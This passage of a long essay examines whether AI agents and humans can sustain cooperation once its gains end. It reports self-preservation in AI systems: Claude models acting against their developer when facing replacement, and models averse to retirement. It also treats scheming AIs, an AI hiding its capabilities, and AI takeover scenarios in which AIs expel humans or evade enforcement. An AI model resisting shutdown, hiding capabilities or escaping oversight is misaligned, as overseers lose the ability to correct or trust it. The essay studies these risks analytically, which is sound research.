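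Members must also care enough about the future. Suppose the coalition divides a new prize every round. If member 4 helped to expel member 3, it might get 44% of the prize for one round before member 5 expelled it, instead of 33% in every round. It would prefer the quick gain only if the weight it gave the future (β) were below 0.25, so even fairly impatient members have reason not to expel one another.

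### AI agents as members

Acemoglu and colleagues were writing about politics, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. An agent's power might consist of the hardware it controls, the money it manages or its access to other systems. Capable agents might be better than generals at working out who would expel whom, but their power could change faster. In the coalition whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, an upgrade that raises the strongest member above 7, the combined power of the other two, lets it rule alone, and the others might have no time to respond.

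The effect of copying is harder to predict. A copy adds little power if it has nothing to run on, and it might not count as a new member. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulation in which sixteen providers of planning software and sixteen exact copies of their planners served customers using four computing slots. The simulation ran under three sets of rules about who owned a copy and who was responsible for its work. The tasks and completion times were identical under all three, but under one of them copying created no new participant.

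Suppose that agent 5, in a coalition with agents 3 and 4, makes a copy that controls another 5 units of power. If the two copies act as one party, they have 10 of the 17 units and rule alone. If they are separate, selfish parties with exactly equal power, they still win, because neither can expel the other and so the pair is stable. But if the copy has 5.1 units, the pair is no longer stable, and agents 3, 4 and 5 expel the copy. Exact ties would be rare among generals, but identical programs on identical hardware could easily produce them.

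*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* includes an argument for expecting copies to act as one. If two agents share a decision procedure, each can in effect choose for both, as a person could "control" what an identical copy of themselves would do. However, *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that two instances might behave similarly while pursuing different goals, which makes it hard to tell which instances form a single agent. Other members of a coalition might therefore not know how many parties they are dealing with.

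The model also gives some support to the hope that people could play AIs off against each other. Suppose humans have power 5 and two AIs have powers 3 and 4. Together the AIs could expel the humans, but the stronger AI would then expel the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses. The humans are safe even if neither AI cares about them or needs their work. But if the AIs could act as one party, they would have power 7 against the humans' 5, and the humans would lose their protection.

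*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions this strategy but says such interactions are difficult to formalise. It also suggests that one AI might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other AI. A large technological lead would remove the balance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares humans and AIs to two countries with nuclear weapons, and asks what happens if one of them finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues, that side would have more than half of the power.

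### Stability among language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied how language models sort themselves into groups. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 in each of six conditions. In the main experiments, six agents formed groups to answer a question that might require mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its group or leave, but only one could move.

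Guo and colleagues called an outcome stable if no single agent said it would rather join another group or work alone. They counted an episode as unstable if the agents had not settled after 30 rounds. Groups chosen at random were stable in 28.3% of episodes. Stability was 41.8% when the experimenters asked the agents only for their preferences, and 58.4% when they asked them to reason step by step. It reached 73.2% with a prompt that asked each agent to consider the members' skills, how well those skills fitted together and how hard it would be to coordinate. With that prompt, episodes with four agents were stable 82.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for episodes with ten.

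Groups were most stable in the conditions where agents gave the same answer when asked the same question again. Guo and colleagues conclude that predictable preferences matter more for stability than good ones. Their own payoff formula, which subtracts a coordination cost from the group's joint ability and divides the rest equally, illustrates the difference. By that formula, the first GPT-4 agent would earn about 0.57 alone and at most about 0.19 in a pair. The other agents would also do better alone, yet the groups had about two members on average, so many agents apparently accepted groups that made them worse off.

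This kind of stability also differs from self-enforcement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which uses the same definition, points out that several agents might still gain by breaking away together. Guo and colleagues' agents had no power over each other and could not expel anyone, so the experiment did not test whether fear of expulsion would keep a group together. A coalition of 3, 4 and 5 depends on the weaker member of each pair refusing to join an attack, and the experiment does suggest that an agent with inconsistent preferences might agree to one by mistake.

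Language models may also stay together for reasons that the balance-of-power model leaves out. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of AI agents working on long coding projects, describes agents that passed up a better option to honour a standing coalition, and agents that gave a slot to a favoured partner when others had similar requests. Loyalty to a coalition could hold it together even if the powers were unbalanced. Favouritism could leave an outsider with nothing despite a balance of power.

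### Exile, cost and secrecy

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that expelled members never return. This is doubtful for AI agents, because someone might restore a deleted agent from a backup. The possibility of return weakens the fear that holds the coalition together. Suppose members 4 and 5 expel member 3. If member 5 then turned on member 4, member 4 could bring back member 3, and together they would have 7 against 5. Member 4 therefore has less to fear from allying with member 5, so member 3 is less safe. But the others may also hesitate to expel someone who could come back for revenge.

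The model also assumes that expulsion destroys none of the prize. The coalition of 3, 4 and 5 remains stable without this assumption if every expulsion destroys the same fraction of the prize. But strong members are usually harder to expel than weak ones, and that can make the coalition less stable. Suppose that expelling member 3 destroys 10% of the prize and expelling member 4 destroys half of what remains. Once members 4 and 5 have expelled member 3, member 5 gets 56% of the remaining prize if it leaves member 4 alone and 50% if it expels member 4, so the pair is stable. Member 4 can therefore safely help to expel member 3, which raises its share of the original prize from 33% to 40%.

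How much an attacker would lose by turning on the weakest member therefore matters most. In a review of power sharing in authoritarian regimes, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a ruler who promises a challenger part of the spoils shares power only if the challenger also has enough power to harm the ruler for breaking the deal. In a coalition of humans and AIs, an AI's reluctance to fight other AIs would not protect humans if the AI could attack them with little loss to itself.

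Perhaps the least realistic assumption for AI agents is that everyone knows how much power everyone else has. In Mohseni's model, capable AIs have a reason to hide their abilities if humans would otherwise halt them. Suppose member 4's power has secretly grown to 6. It can now accept member 5's invitation to expel member 3, because each expects to beat the other afterwards. Public tests of capability would help prevent such mistakes, but they would not restrain an agent that turned out to have more than half the power.

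*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) proves that when players can sign binding agreements and share the resulting surplus, a coalition of everyone lasts once it has formed. This holds however little the players value the future, and even if any member may end the agreement. But in Heitzig's model the full coalition still produces more in total than any other arrangement, so the gains from cooperation have not ended.

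Promises can have the opposite effect when the members are dividing a fixed prize. Two AI agents might each deposit money that they would lose by attacking the other. If any pair in the coalition of 3, 4 and 5 could do this, members 3 and 4 would choose each other, since each would get a larger share than it would with the stronger member 5. They could then expel member 5 without fearing that one of them would attack the other afterwards.

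## The view that commitments can bind agents after the gains end

On this view, agents that expect their gains from cooperation to end can bind themselves while they still need each other. They can do this with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes later defection impossible or unprofitable. For example, two allies could each put up a deposit that they would lose by attacking the other. The deposit can keep them from defecting after the gains end, even without fear, goodwill or a shared future.

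A bare promise is usually not enough. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an advanced AI that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so the AI is worse off for being unable to make a promise she would believe. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem. He is stranded and can get a lift only by promising money that he will have no reason to pay once he is safe.

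### How the devices work

The simplest device is a bond. On the last day of the contract for machine time, each trader gets 3 if both cooperate, but could get 5 by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Suppose each has deposited 2.5 with an escrow agent, who keeps the deposit of any trader that defects. Defecting on a cooperator now brings 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting on a defector brings 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both traders therefore cooperate, even though the weight of the future (β) is 0.

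A bond deters defection if the forfeit is at least as large as the gain from defecting, which is 2 here. If the escrow agent catches only 80% of defections, the expected forfeit is 80% of the deposit, so the deposit must be at least 2.5.

One deposit can cover a contract of any length if the first defection forfeits it and releases the victim's deposit. Without that release, the victim would lose money by refusing to cooperate with a partner who had nothing left to lose. Backward induction, which ruled out cooperation in the ten-round game, now supports it. The deposits make both traders cooperate in the last round, and in every earlier round a defector would lose its deposit and all the cooperation still to come.

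A hostage works like a bond but need not be worth anything to the party holding it. Kings once sent their sons to live at a rival's court, and an AI might hand over the only key to its stored memories. A party holding a large sum of money may be tempted to keep it, but it has no such temptation with a hostage that only the giver values.

A bond deters defection only if the holder can still seize it when the AI defects. An AI that has learned to break into the escrow account has nothing at stake. The bond must also still exceed what the AI could gain by defecting. An AI that deposited 2.5 when it could gain 2 by defecting will give up the deposit once it can gain 20.

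A contract does not require the parties to hand over anything in advance, but someone must be able to collect the payments afterwards. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract as a set of payments between players that depend on what each player does. As with the damages in Salib and Goldstein's proposal, a large enough payment to the victim removes the gain from cheating. Both sides must accept the terms. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005), cited in *CoopEval*, showed that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's agreement.

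Courts can enforce contracts, but they are too expensive to use for a trade on the traders' last day. Software might enforce them more cheaply by holding the buyer's payment until the machines pass a test. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists cryptography, trusted hardware and "smart contracts" among the tools that let people hand increasingly complicated commitments to computers, including ones that depend on later events.

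A mediator acts for the players instead of punishing them. Each trader can either choose its own move or let the mediator choose for it, and both know the mediator's rule in advance. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one does, the mediator defects on that trader's behalf. A trader's payoffs are then these:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
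|---|---|---|---|
| **Trader delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Trader cooperates directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Trader defects directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the partner delegates too. The mediator needs no deposit and no power to collect fines. But the traders must be unable to take back control after delegating, and both must trust the mediator to follow its rule.

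Agents that can read each other's code may not need a third party. In program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that will choose its move, and each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both traders submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, its program defects and the other trader gets at most 1. Neither trader can therefore gain by switching programs, even in a single round. The program only compares two pieces of text, so it does not get stuck predicting a program that is predicting it.

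This version is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space will defect on each other. It is also harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can reliably predict what the model will do from its prompt and the billions of numerical weights that also determine its behaviour. The partner must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the owner cannot replace it afterwards.

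Some agents may rely only on knowing that they tend to make similar decisions. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports that language models generally cooperated more with partners with higher similarity scores. But it made little difference whether the scores came from meaningful tests or were arbitrary, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. An agent that could fake its score could therefore exploit them.

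An AI might also bind itself by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* suggests that an AI could give itself a strong dislike of lying, and compares this to a spell that people could cast on themselves before a business negotiation to prove they had to tell the truth. If partners know the AI could do this, they can learn something from its failure to do so. After the change, the AI would have a reason not to reverse it, since it would dislike the lies that would follow. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people have a similar reason to become promise-keepers. The hard part for an AI is probably proving that it has changed, because its partners would need some way to check what it wants.

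### Whether language models use such devices

Tewolde and colleagues compare contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that depend on later rounds. In repetition, the same players meet again. In reputation, players change partners but can see each other's records. The paper proves that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among purely self-interested players. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, then under each mechanism the players can get the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning one that does not rely on threats a player would not want to carry out. The proofs use plans like grim trigger, in which everyone returns to the original equilibrium after any departure from the plan.

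The theorem covers repetition and reputation only if the chance of another round is high enough. Reputation also requires that players can see how their partner's earlier partners behaved, how those partners' own earlier partners behaved, and so on. Contracts and mediators work in a single round, so they could still hold on the traders' last day. But none of the four mechanisms guarantees cooperation, because in the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues study, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract on offer.

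They also tested what language models do under each mechanism. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- In a public goods game, each of three players could free-ride on what the others contributed.
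- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, each player could gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the models could see the last three rounds. For contracts and mediators, every model in a match proposed a contract or mediator, the models voted, and the winning proposal applied. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

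The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what the models would get if everyone defected and 1 if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, with partners' past partners** | 0.227 | Not calculated |
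| **Reputation, own record only** | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediator** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contract** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection drove it out. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection favoured cooperation. The models usually gave their own payoffs as at least part of the reason for their choices, so it appears that much of this cooperation was instrumental.

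Many of the models could design a workable device. In most settings, at least one proposal won the approval of every model in the match 70% to 90% of the time. Using a device was sometimes harder than designing one. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 with mediators, and in some cases it identified delegating as its best move but chose at random to stay unpredictable. Tewolde suggests that contracts may have worked best because they make the changed payoffs explicit, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's record for itself. He also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might rank higher.

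The contracts and mediators in the benchmark could not fail, because the experimenters applied their terms automatically. The results are therefore good evidence that self-interested models will accept and use a reliable device. The benchmark did not test whether a device would bind a model able to defeat it.

More reliable commitment devices could also harm others. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Two AI sellers could sign a contract to keep prices high, with a fine for whichever undercut the other. An AI could also make a threat more believable by posting a large bond that it would lose if it backed down, which would give its victim more reason to give in.

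### Why the promise has to come early

The theorem applies only if some outcome is better for every player than the equilibrium they are in. Once the gains from cooperation have ended, there may be no such outcome. If there is none, no commitment device can help, because a party that would lose by signing an agreement will not sign it.

Payments can postpone that point. In the earlier example of a one-sided decline, a partner's cooperation becomes worth x less to an agent, while the partner still gets 3 from mutual cooperation. When x reaches 2, the agent gets only 1 from mutual cooperation, the same as from mutual defection, so a mediator that can only choose moves has nothing to offer it. Under a contract, though, the partner could pay the agent 1, leaving each with 2. Such payments can benefit both until x reaches 4, when mutual cooperation gives them a total of only 2, the same as mutual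 defection.

Once the gains from cooperation end, only a promise made earlier can sustain it. Suppose human help is worth 10 to an AI this year and will be worth nothing next year. Humans want the AI to leave them some resources next year, which would mean a loss of 4 for the AI. Next year the AI would refuse, since humans would have nothing to offer in return. This year, humans can make the promise a condition of their help, and the AI still comes out 6 ahead. Next year it will want to keep the 4 too, so it must stand to lose at least that much by breaking the promise. Renegotiation is less of a danger here, because humans would lose by releasing the AI from its promise.

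### When power is shifting

The party that most needs to make a promise is often the hardest to hold to it. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) studied this problem in war, where two states may fight even though some settlement would have left both better off. In Mohseni's summary, nobody can rely on a growing power's promise to honour the present terms once it has become the stronger side. The weakening side may therefore choose to act early.

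Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year for two years. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from 70% this year to 20% next year. The winner takes all the income from then on, and the war costs each side 10. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, the rising state has to offer it only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 next year to avoid a war. Even if the declining state received all of this year's income, waiting would give it only 110 in total, so it attacks.

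The rising state then expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 70 a year and the rising state 30, for totals of 140 and 60. But in the second year, the rising state would have no reason to hand over 70 when 10 would be enough to keep the peace.

Mohseni applies this reasoning to the transition from AI that depends on humans to AI that does not. In the first of two periods, humans and the AI agree on how to divide resources. Humans can then halt the transition, and both sides keep what they have. If humans let it continue, the two sides bargain again in the second period, when the AI may be more independent and have more bargaining power. Humans halt the transition if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first. They are more likely to halt it the more independent the AI will be, the more bargaining power it will have,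 and the more humans would lose if bargaining failed.

Both sides can lose a great deal this way. In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability (κ) would rise from 2 to 100. If the AI does not care about humans, the model's formulas give humans about 62% of the resources in the first period and a payoff of 0.84, while the AI produces 0.76. Humans then halt, because their payoff would fall to 0.13 if they let the AI become fully independent. But by the time the AI was independent, resources would have been productive enough for a 25% share to give humans 0.92. The AI would have produced 75 with the rest, almost a hundred times what it produces when humans halt.

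Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit in the first period to a second-period share, humans never halt when continuing could make both sides better off.

Moderate alignment does not prevent wasteful halts and can make them more common. Mohseni tried many combinations of second-period independence and bargaining power. Wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the combinations when the AI cared nothing for humans (α = 0). This rose to 86% when α was 0.8, because the AI gave humans such good terms in the first period that they had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappeared only when α was above about 0.995.

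The proof assumes that the commitment will hold. Mohseni warns that a commitment device must bind a party that may later be able to outthink its enforcer, and that its terms will reflect each side's bargaining power when they are written. Both problems are reasons to build such devices while humans can still halt the transition. It is also unclear who would enforce them against a very capable AI. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on that AI's values.

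Yudkowsky and Soares reject such bargains altogether. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. It offers to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a wonderful human future if humans let it become a superintelligence. They argue that humans should refuse, since the AI would not keep the deal, partly because it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake.

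That is a strong objection to trusting the AI's word. A bond or an enforced contract can work even if the AI doesn't value promises, but only if the AI cannot escape the penalty, and a superintelligence might well get around anything that people could design beforehand. Commitment devices are more promising between AIs of similar strength, or for an AI that no longer needs humans but still cannot evade the institutions that enforce its agreements.

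### Promises from humans to AIs

Humans may also want an AI to trust them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers an AI that secretly works against its developer but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A more capable model will soon replace it and may not share its goals. Since this AI has few good options, developers could offer to pay it, for example, to demonstrate its misalignment or report security flaws it knows about.

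The payment would be a donation to a foundation that looked after the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people, perhaps with much better tools, could judge whether the AI had really cooperated. By then the AI would have done its part and would probably be out of use. Humans would have nothing more to gain from it, so they would be tempted to withhold the money, as a trader is tempted to cheat on the last day of trading.

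*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an earlier proposal, works out when an AI should accept such an offer. Let P be the chance that humans stay in control if the AI cooperates, and let d be the amount by which its defection would lower that chance. The payment is worth C to the AI, and a takeover by AIs is worth T. An AI that cooperates gets C if humans stay in control and T if they do not. An AI that defects gets nothing if humans stay in control, but makes a takeover more likely. Cooperation is better for it when

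C × P > T × d.

Suppose that P is 0.8 and the AI's defection would lower it by only 0.01. The payment must be worth just over 1.25% of the value of a takeover, or 12.5% if the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that humans will pay. A stronger AI whose defection would lower P by 0.4 needs a payment worth half the value of a takeover even if it trusts humans completely. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance of payment, it would need five times the value of a takeover, which humans could not offer.

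Lukas Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. Suppose humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources, but there is only a 50% chance they will follow through. If the AI halves the value again because it is unsure of its evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of future resources to it. That might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but humans would have to offer such a large share to do it. Deals therefore look most promising with AIs that are weak or easy to satisfy.

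*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes several reasons for an AI to doubt an offer. It may not know whether the offer is real, since developers control what it sees and can give it false beliefs. It may also fear that someone will take the payment back. A developer could wire money to an account and give the AI the password, but the AI could not go to court if the money disappeared, unless it had legal rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose. People can also change their minds. One reader of Finnveden's notes added that no AI company can guarantee that it will have the power to keep promises about the distant future.

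Even discussing a deal is risky for the AI. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris point out that humans may learn its secrets during the negotiation, while the AI by default forgets that the negotiation took place. The *Taxonomy* suggests reducing this risk by telling every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned. A model's willingness to discuss terms would then reveal nothing about its goals.

Some proposals for making human promises credible resemble devices that two AIs might use. The foundation is a kind of escrow agent, so the AI has to trust the foundation's trustees more than it trusts the developer. The *Taxonomy* favours quick payments that the AI can check and nobody can reverse, because these do not depend on what people decide later. Finnveden notes that small promises are easier to believe, since faking all the evidence for a small favour might be harder for a developer than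 doing the favour. Larger offers can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly large one may create more.

An AI also needs a way to tell a real offer from a test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes that developers choose a string of text and never lie to a model in a message that contains it. They would normally remove the string from users' requests, so a model would see it only in messages that someone had checked for honesty. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on Finnveden's idea that companies should publish rules about when they intend to be honest with AIs. Stricter rules would make offers more believable, but would also rule out more safety tests that rely on deceiving a model.

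Researchers have already kept one promise of this kind. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to tasks it did not want to do, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. However, offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The experiment helps build a record of honest dealing, but it is weak evidence that payment motivates models.

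Payment could encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer describes an AI that hears of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of past scheming, and decides to scheme and keep the evidence. Peter Salib also told Transformer that a deal might be bad for the AI even if humans paid. An AI that reveals its misalignment gives its developers a reason to modify it or withhold it from use, so the payment would have to make up for that as well.

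### Promises to retired models

A developer gains little more from a model after retiring it. Anthropic has nevertheless made some promises to retired models in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). One reason was safety, because in tests some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's main promise to keep the weights of every model that is publicly released or in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to write a report. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic still retires models to make room for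 new ones. In *Model deprecations*, it says it hopes, but does not promise, to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Storing a model's weights costs much less than keeping the model in service, so Anthropic has little to gain by breaking its main promise, which is to preserve them. The promise rests largely on the company's reputation, including among later models that may read about how it treated earlier ones. Preserving the weights also makes other promises possible, since nobody could compensate a model whose weights no longer existed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve access to old models.

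Staying in use may matter more to some models than having their weights stored. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement, while newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, though training could also have changed how they talk about retirement without changing what they would do to avoid it. Storing a model's weights doesn't let it go on working or finish a particular task. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise to store the weights and still leave a model that wants either of these things with a reason to resist retirement.

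## The view that agents can cooperate with nothing further to gain

Most commitment devices fail once an agent can escape the penalty. Some agents might still cooperate, because they keep their word or because they care what happens to their partner. People do both at least some of the time. It is less clear whether a highly capable agent would have any reason to keep its word when breaking it pays, or whether anyone could make such an agent care about its partner.

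### The Foole, the farmers and the knave

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole argue for breaking promises. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is unjust. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when it would gain someone so much that he could ignore everyone else's power. An AI that could seize the power stations and chip factories it depends on would be in much the same position.

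Hobbes replied that without a government to protect them, people need allies to survive. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him. He can't reasonably stake his life on their mistake, even if he turns out to be lucky. Hobbes also argued that a rebel can't reasonably expect to seize a throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

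This is a good reply to an AI that needs allies of similar strength. But it gives an agent a reason to keep agreements only if the agent needs help and cannot count on fooling its helpers, and an AI whose independence (θ) is close to 1 does not need help.

Hume's two farmers lose their harvests because neither cares about the other or trusts him to return a favour. In *Of the obligation of promises*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume explained how promises solve this problem. A person who makes a promise accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it. The second farmer will therefore keep his promise to help tomorrow if he expects to need help next year, but not if he is about to sell his farm and emigrate. Hume added that education and concern for the public interest also give people a moral feeling about promises. That feeling could last after self-interest no longer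 gives them a reason to keep their word.

In the *Enquiry*, Hume considered a "sensible knave" who is generally honest but cheats whenever he can do so safely. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied the knave. He thought that honest people hate treachery too much to weigh it against profit, and value their peace of mind more than anything they could gain by cheating. He also expected most knaves to give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputation. These arguments explain why honest people stay honest, but give the knave little reason to become honest. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume's answer is fully satisfactory. An AI that judges risk well might avoid the knave's mistakes, and it might have no peace of mind to lose.

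### Choosing to be an agent that keeps its word

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to provide a reason for agents to cooperate even when they have nothing further to gain. He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when it gains by doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with partners it expects to keep them too, even when it could gain by cheating. With everyone else, it does what is best for itself.

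Suppose an agent is about to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, in a population of constrained maximisers who always recognise each other. If it is a constrained maximiser too, it gets 3. If it is a would-be defector, its partner recognises this with probability q and defects as well, which leaves it with 1. Otherwise it gets 5. On average, it gets

5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q.

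Defectors earn less than 3 on average when q, the share of would-be defectors whom partners recognise, is above 0.5. They earn 1.4 if partners recognise 90% of them, and 3.8 if partners recognise 30%. The weight of the future (β) doesn't matter, because the agent benefits from its honesty in the same round.

Honest agents need better judgement when there are fewer of them. Let r be the fraction of constrained maximisers in the population. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from others of its kind. From a defector it gets 1 if it recognises the defector and 0 if it does not, so its average payoff is 3r + (1 − r)q. A defector gets 5 − 4q from constrained maximisers and 1 from other defectors, an average of r(5 − 4q) + (1 − r). Honesty pays better when

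q > (1 + r)/(1 + 3r).

| Agents that keep agreements | Share of defectors they must recognise |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 50% |
| **50%** | 60% |
| **10%** | 85% |
| **1%** | 98% |

If nobody else keeps agreements, an agent gains nothing by starting to. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, but still found Gauthier's argument defective. The argument may apply only to a single agent that joins a population of simple rule-followers. When all the agents are choosing what kind of agent to be, each has to guess what the others will choose.

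Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people as at least "translucent", since others can often predict what they will do. It suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read because they sometimes have to deliberate in public. AIs that could read each other's code might have a q close to 1. But people dealing with a much more capable AI might recognise a would-be defector less than half the time.

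An agent might also do better by being less honest than Gauthier's constrained maximiser. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a strategy that cooperates only if its partner would otherwise defect. It does as well as constrained maximisation against copies of itself and against defectors. Against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, it defects and gets 5, while a constrained maximiser gets 3. An AI that chose its disposition purely for gain might therefore cooperate only with partners who would stop cooperating if it cheated. People who relied on the AI so heavily that they would keep helping it whatever it did would have no protection against being cheated.

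### Paying after the rescue

Gauthier's argument is about which disposition to have before making an agreement. Whether to act on that disposition after the other party has done its part is a harder question. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a hitchhiker in a desert who promises a driver a reward for a lift. The hitchhiker cannot lie convincingly and never does anything he believes will be worse for him. The driver can see that he won't pay and leaves him there for the night. The hitchhiker can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he knows he will change his mind when he gets home.

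In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give numbers for a version in which the hitchhiker dies if left behind. He values his life at $1,000,000, and the driver wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose she misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often. A hitchhiker who would pay then expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Being someone who would pay is better even if the driver is right only 50.03% of the time.

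Once the hitchhiker is safe, though, he would lose nothing by keeping the $1,000. Gauthier believed the hitchhiker should still pay. As MacIntosh summarises the reasoning in *Two Gauthiers?*, if it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep agreements with similar agents, it is rational to act on that disposition. Darwall (2022) describes Gauthier as moving from the claim that agents should accept a theory of rational conduct to the claim that the theory is correct.

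Parfit rejected that step. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him so irrational that threats no longer affect him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but the man's behaviour under its influence is still irrational.

In Parfit's other example, one man on an island has enslaved another by threatening to blow them both up, and he always carries out his threats. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats and convincing himself that ignoring them is rational. One day his former master forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the freed slave hands over a coconut. He refuses, and both die. Parfit argues that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one, because doing so was disastrous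 for him and better for no one.

To predict what an AI will do, we need to know whether it will pay more than whether paying is rational. Parfit agrees that being trustworthy can benefit people who cannot hide their intentions, and a trustworthy hitchhiker does pay. But his objection is a serious problem if the AI can reconsider its dispositions. An AI that became trustworthy only because trustworthiness was useful would have reason to stop being trustworthy once it was safe, and a driver who foresaw this would leave it in the desert.

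One reply is Edward McClennen's argument, in his theory of resolute choice, that an agent can judge a plan as a whole and then carry it out, as long as nothing unexpected happens. The hitchhiker knew from the start that he could keep the money once he got home, so he learns nothing new when he arrives. If he reconsiders anyway, he is the kind of person drivers leave behind, and he does worse by his own standards than someone who sticks to the plan.

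Gauthier later proposed a similar test, which also handles the case of Parfit's island. An agent should carry out a plan only if it will end up better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Under this test, the hitchhiker should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than being left in the desert. The former slave should not carry out his plan, because he would end up dead, and his life as a slave was still worth living. An agent could therefore keep its promises without also following every other policy that had once seemed useful. But a straightforward maximiser could still ask why it should compare paying with never having promised, when it can no longer choose not to have promised.

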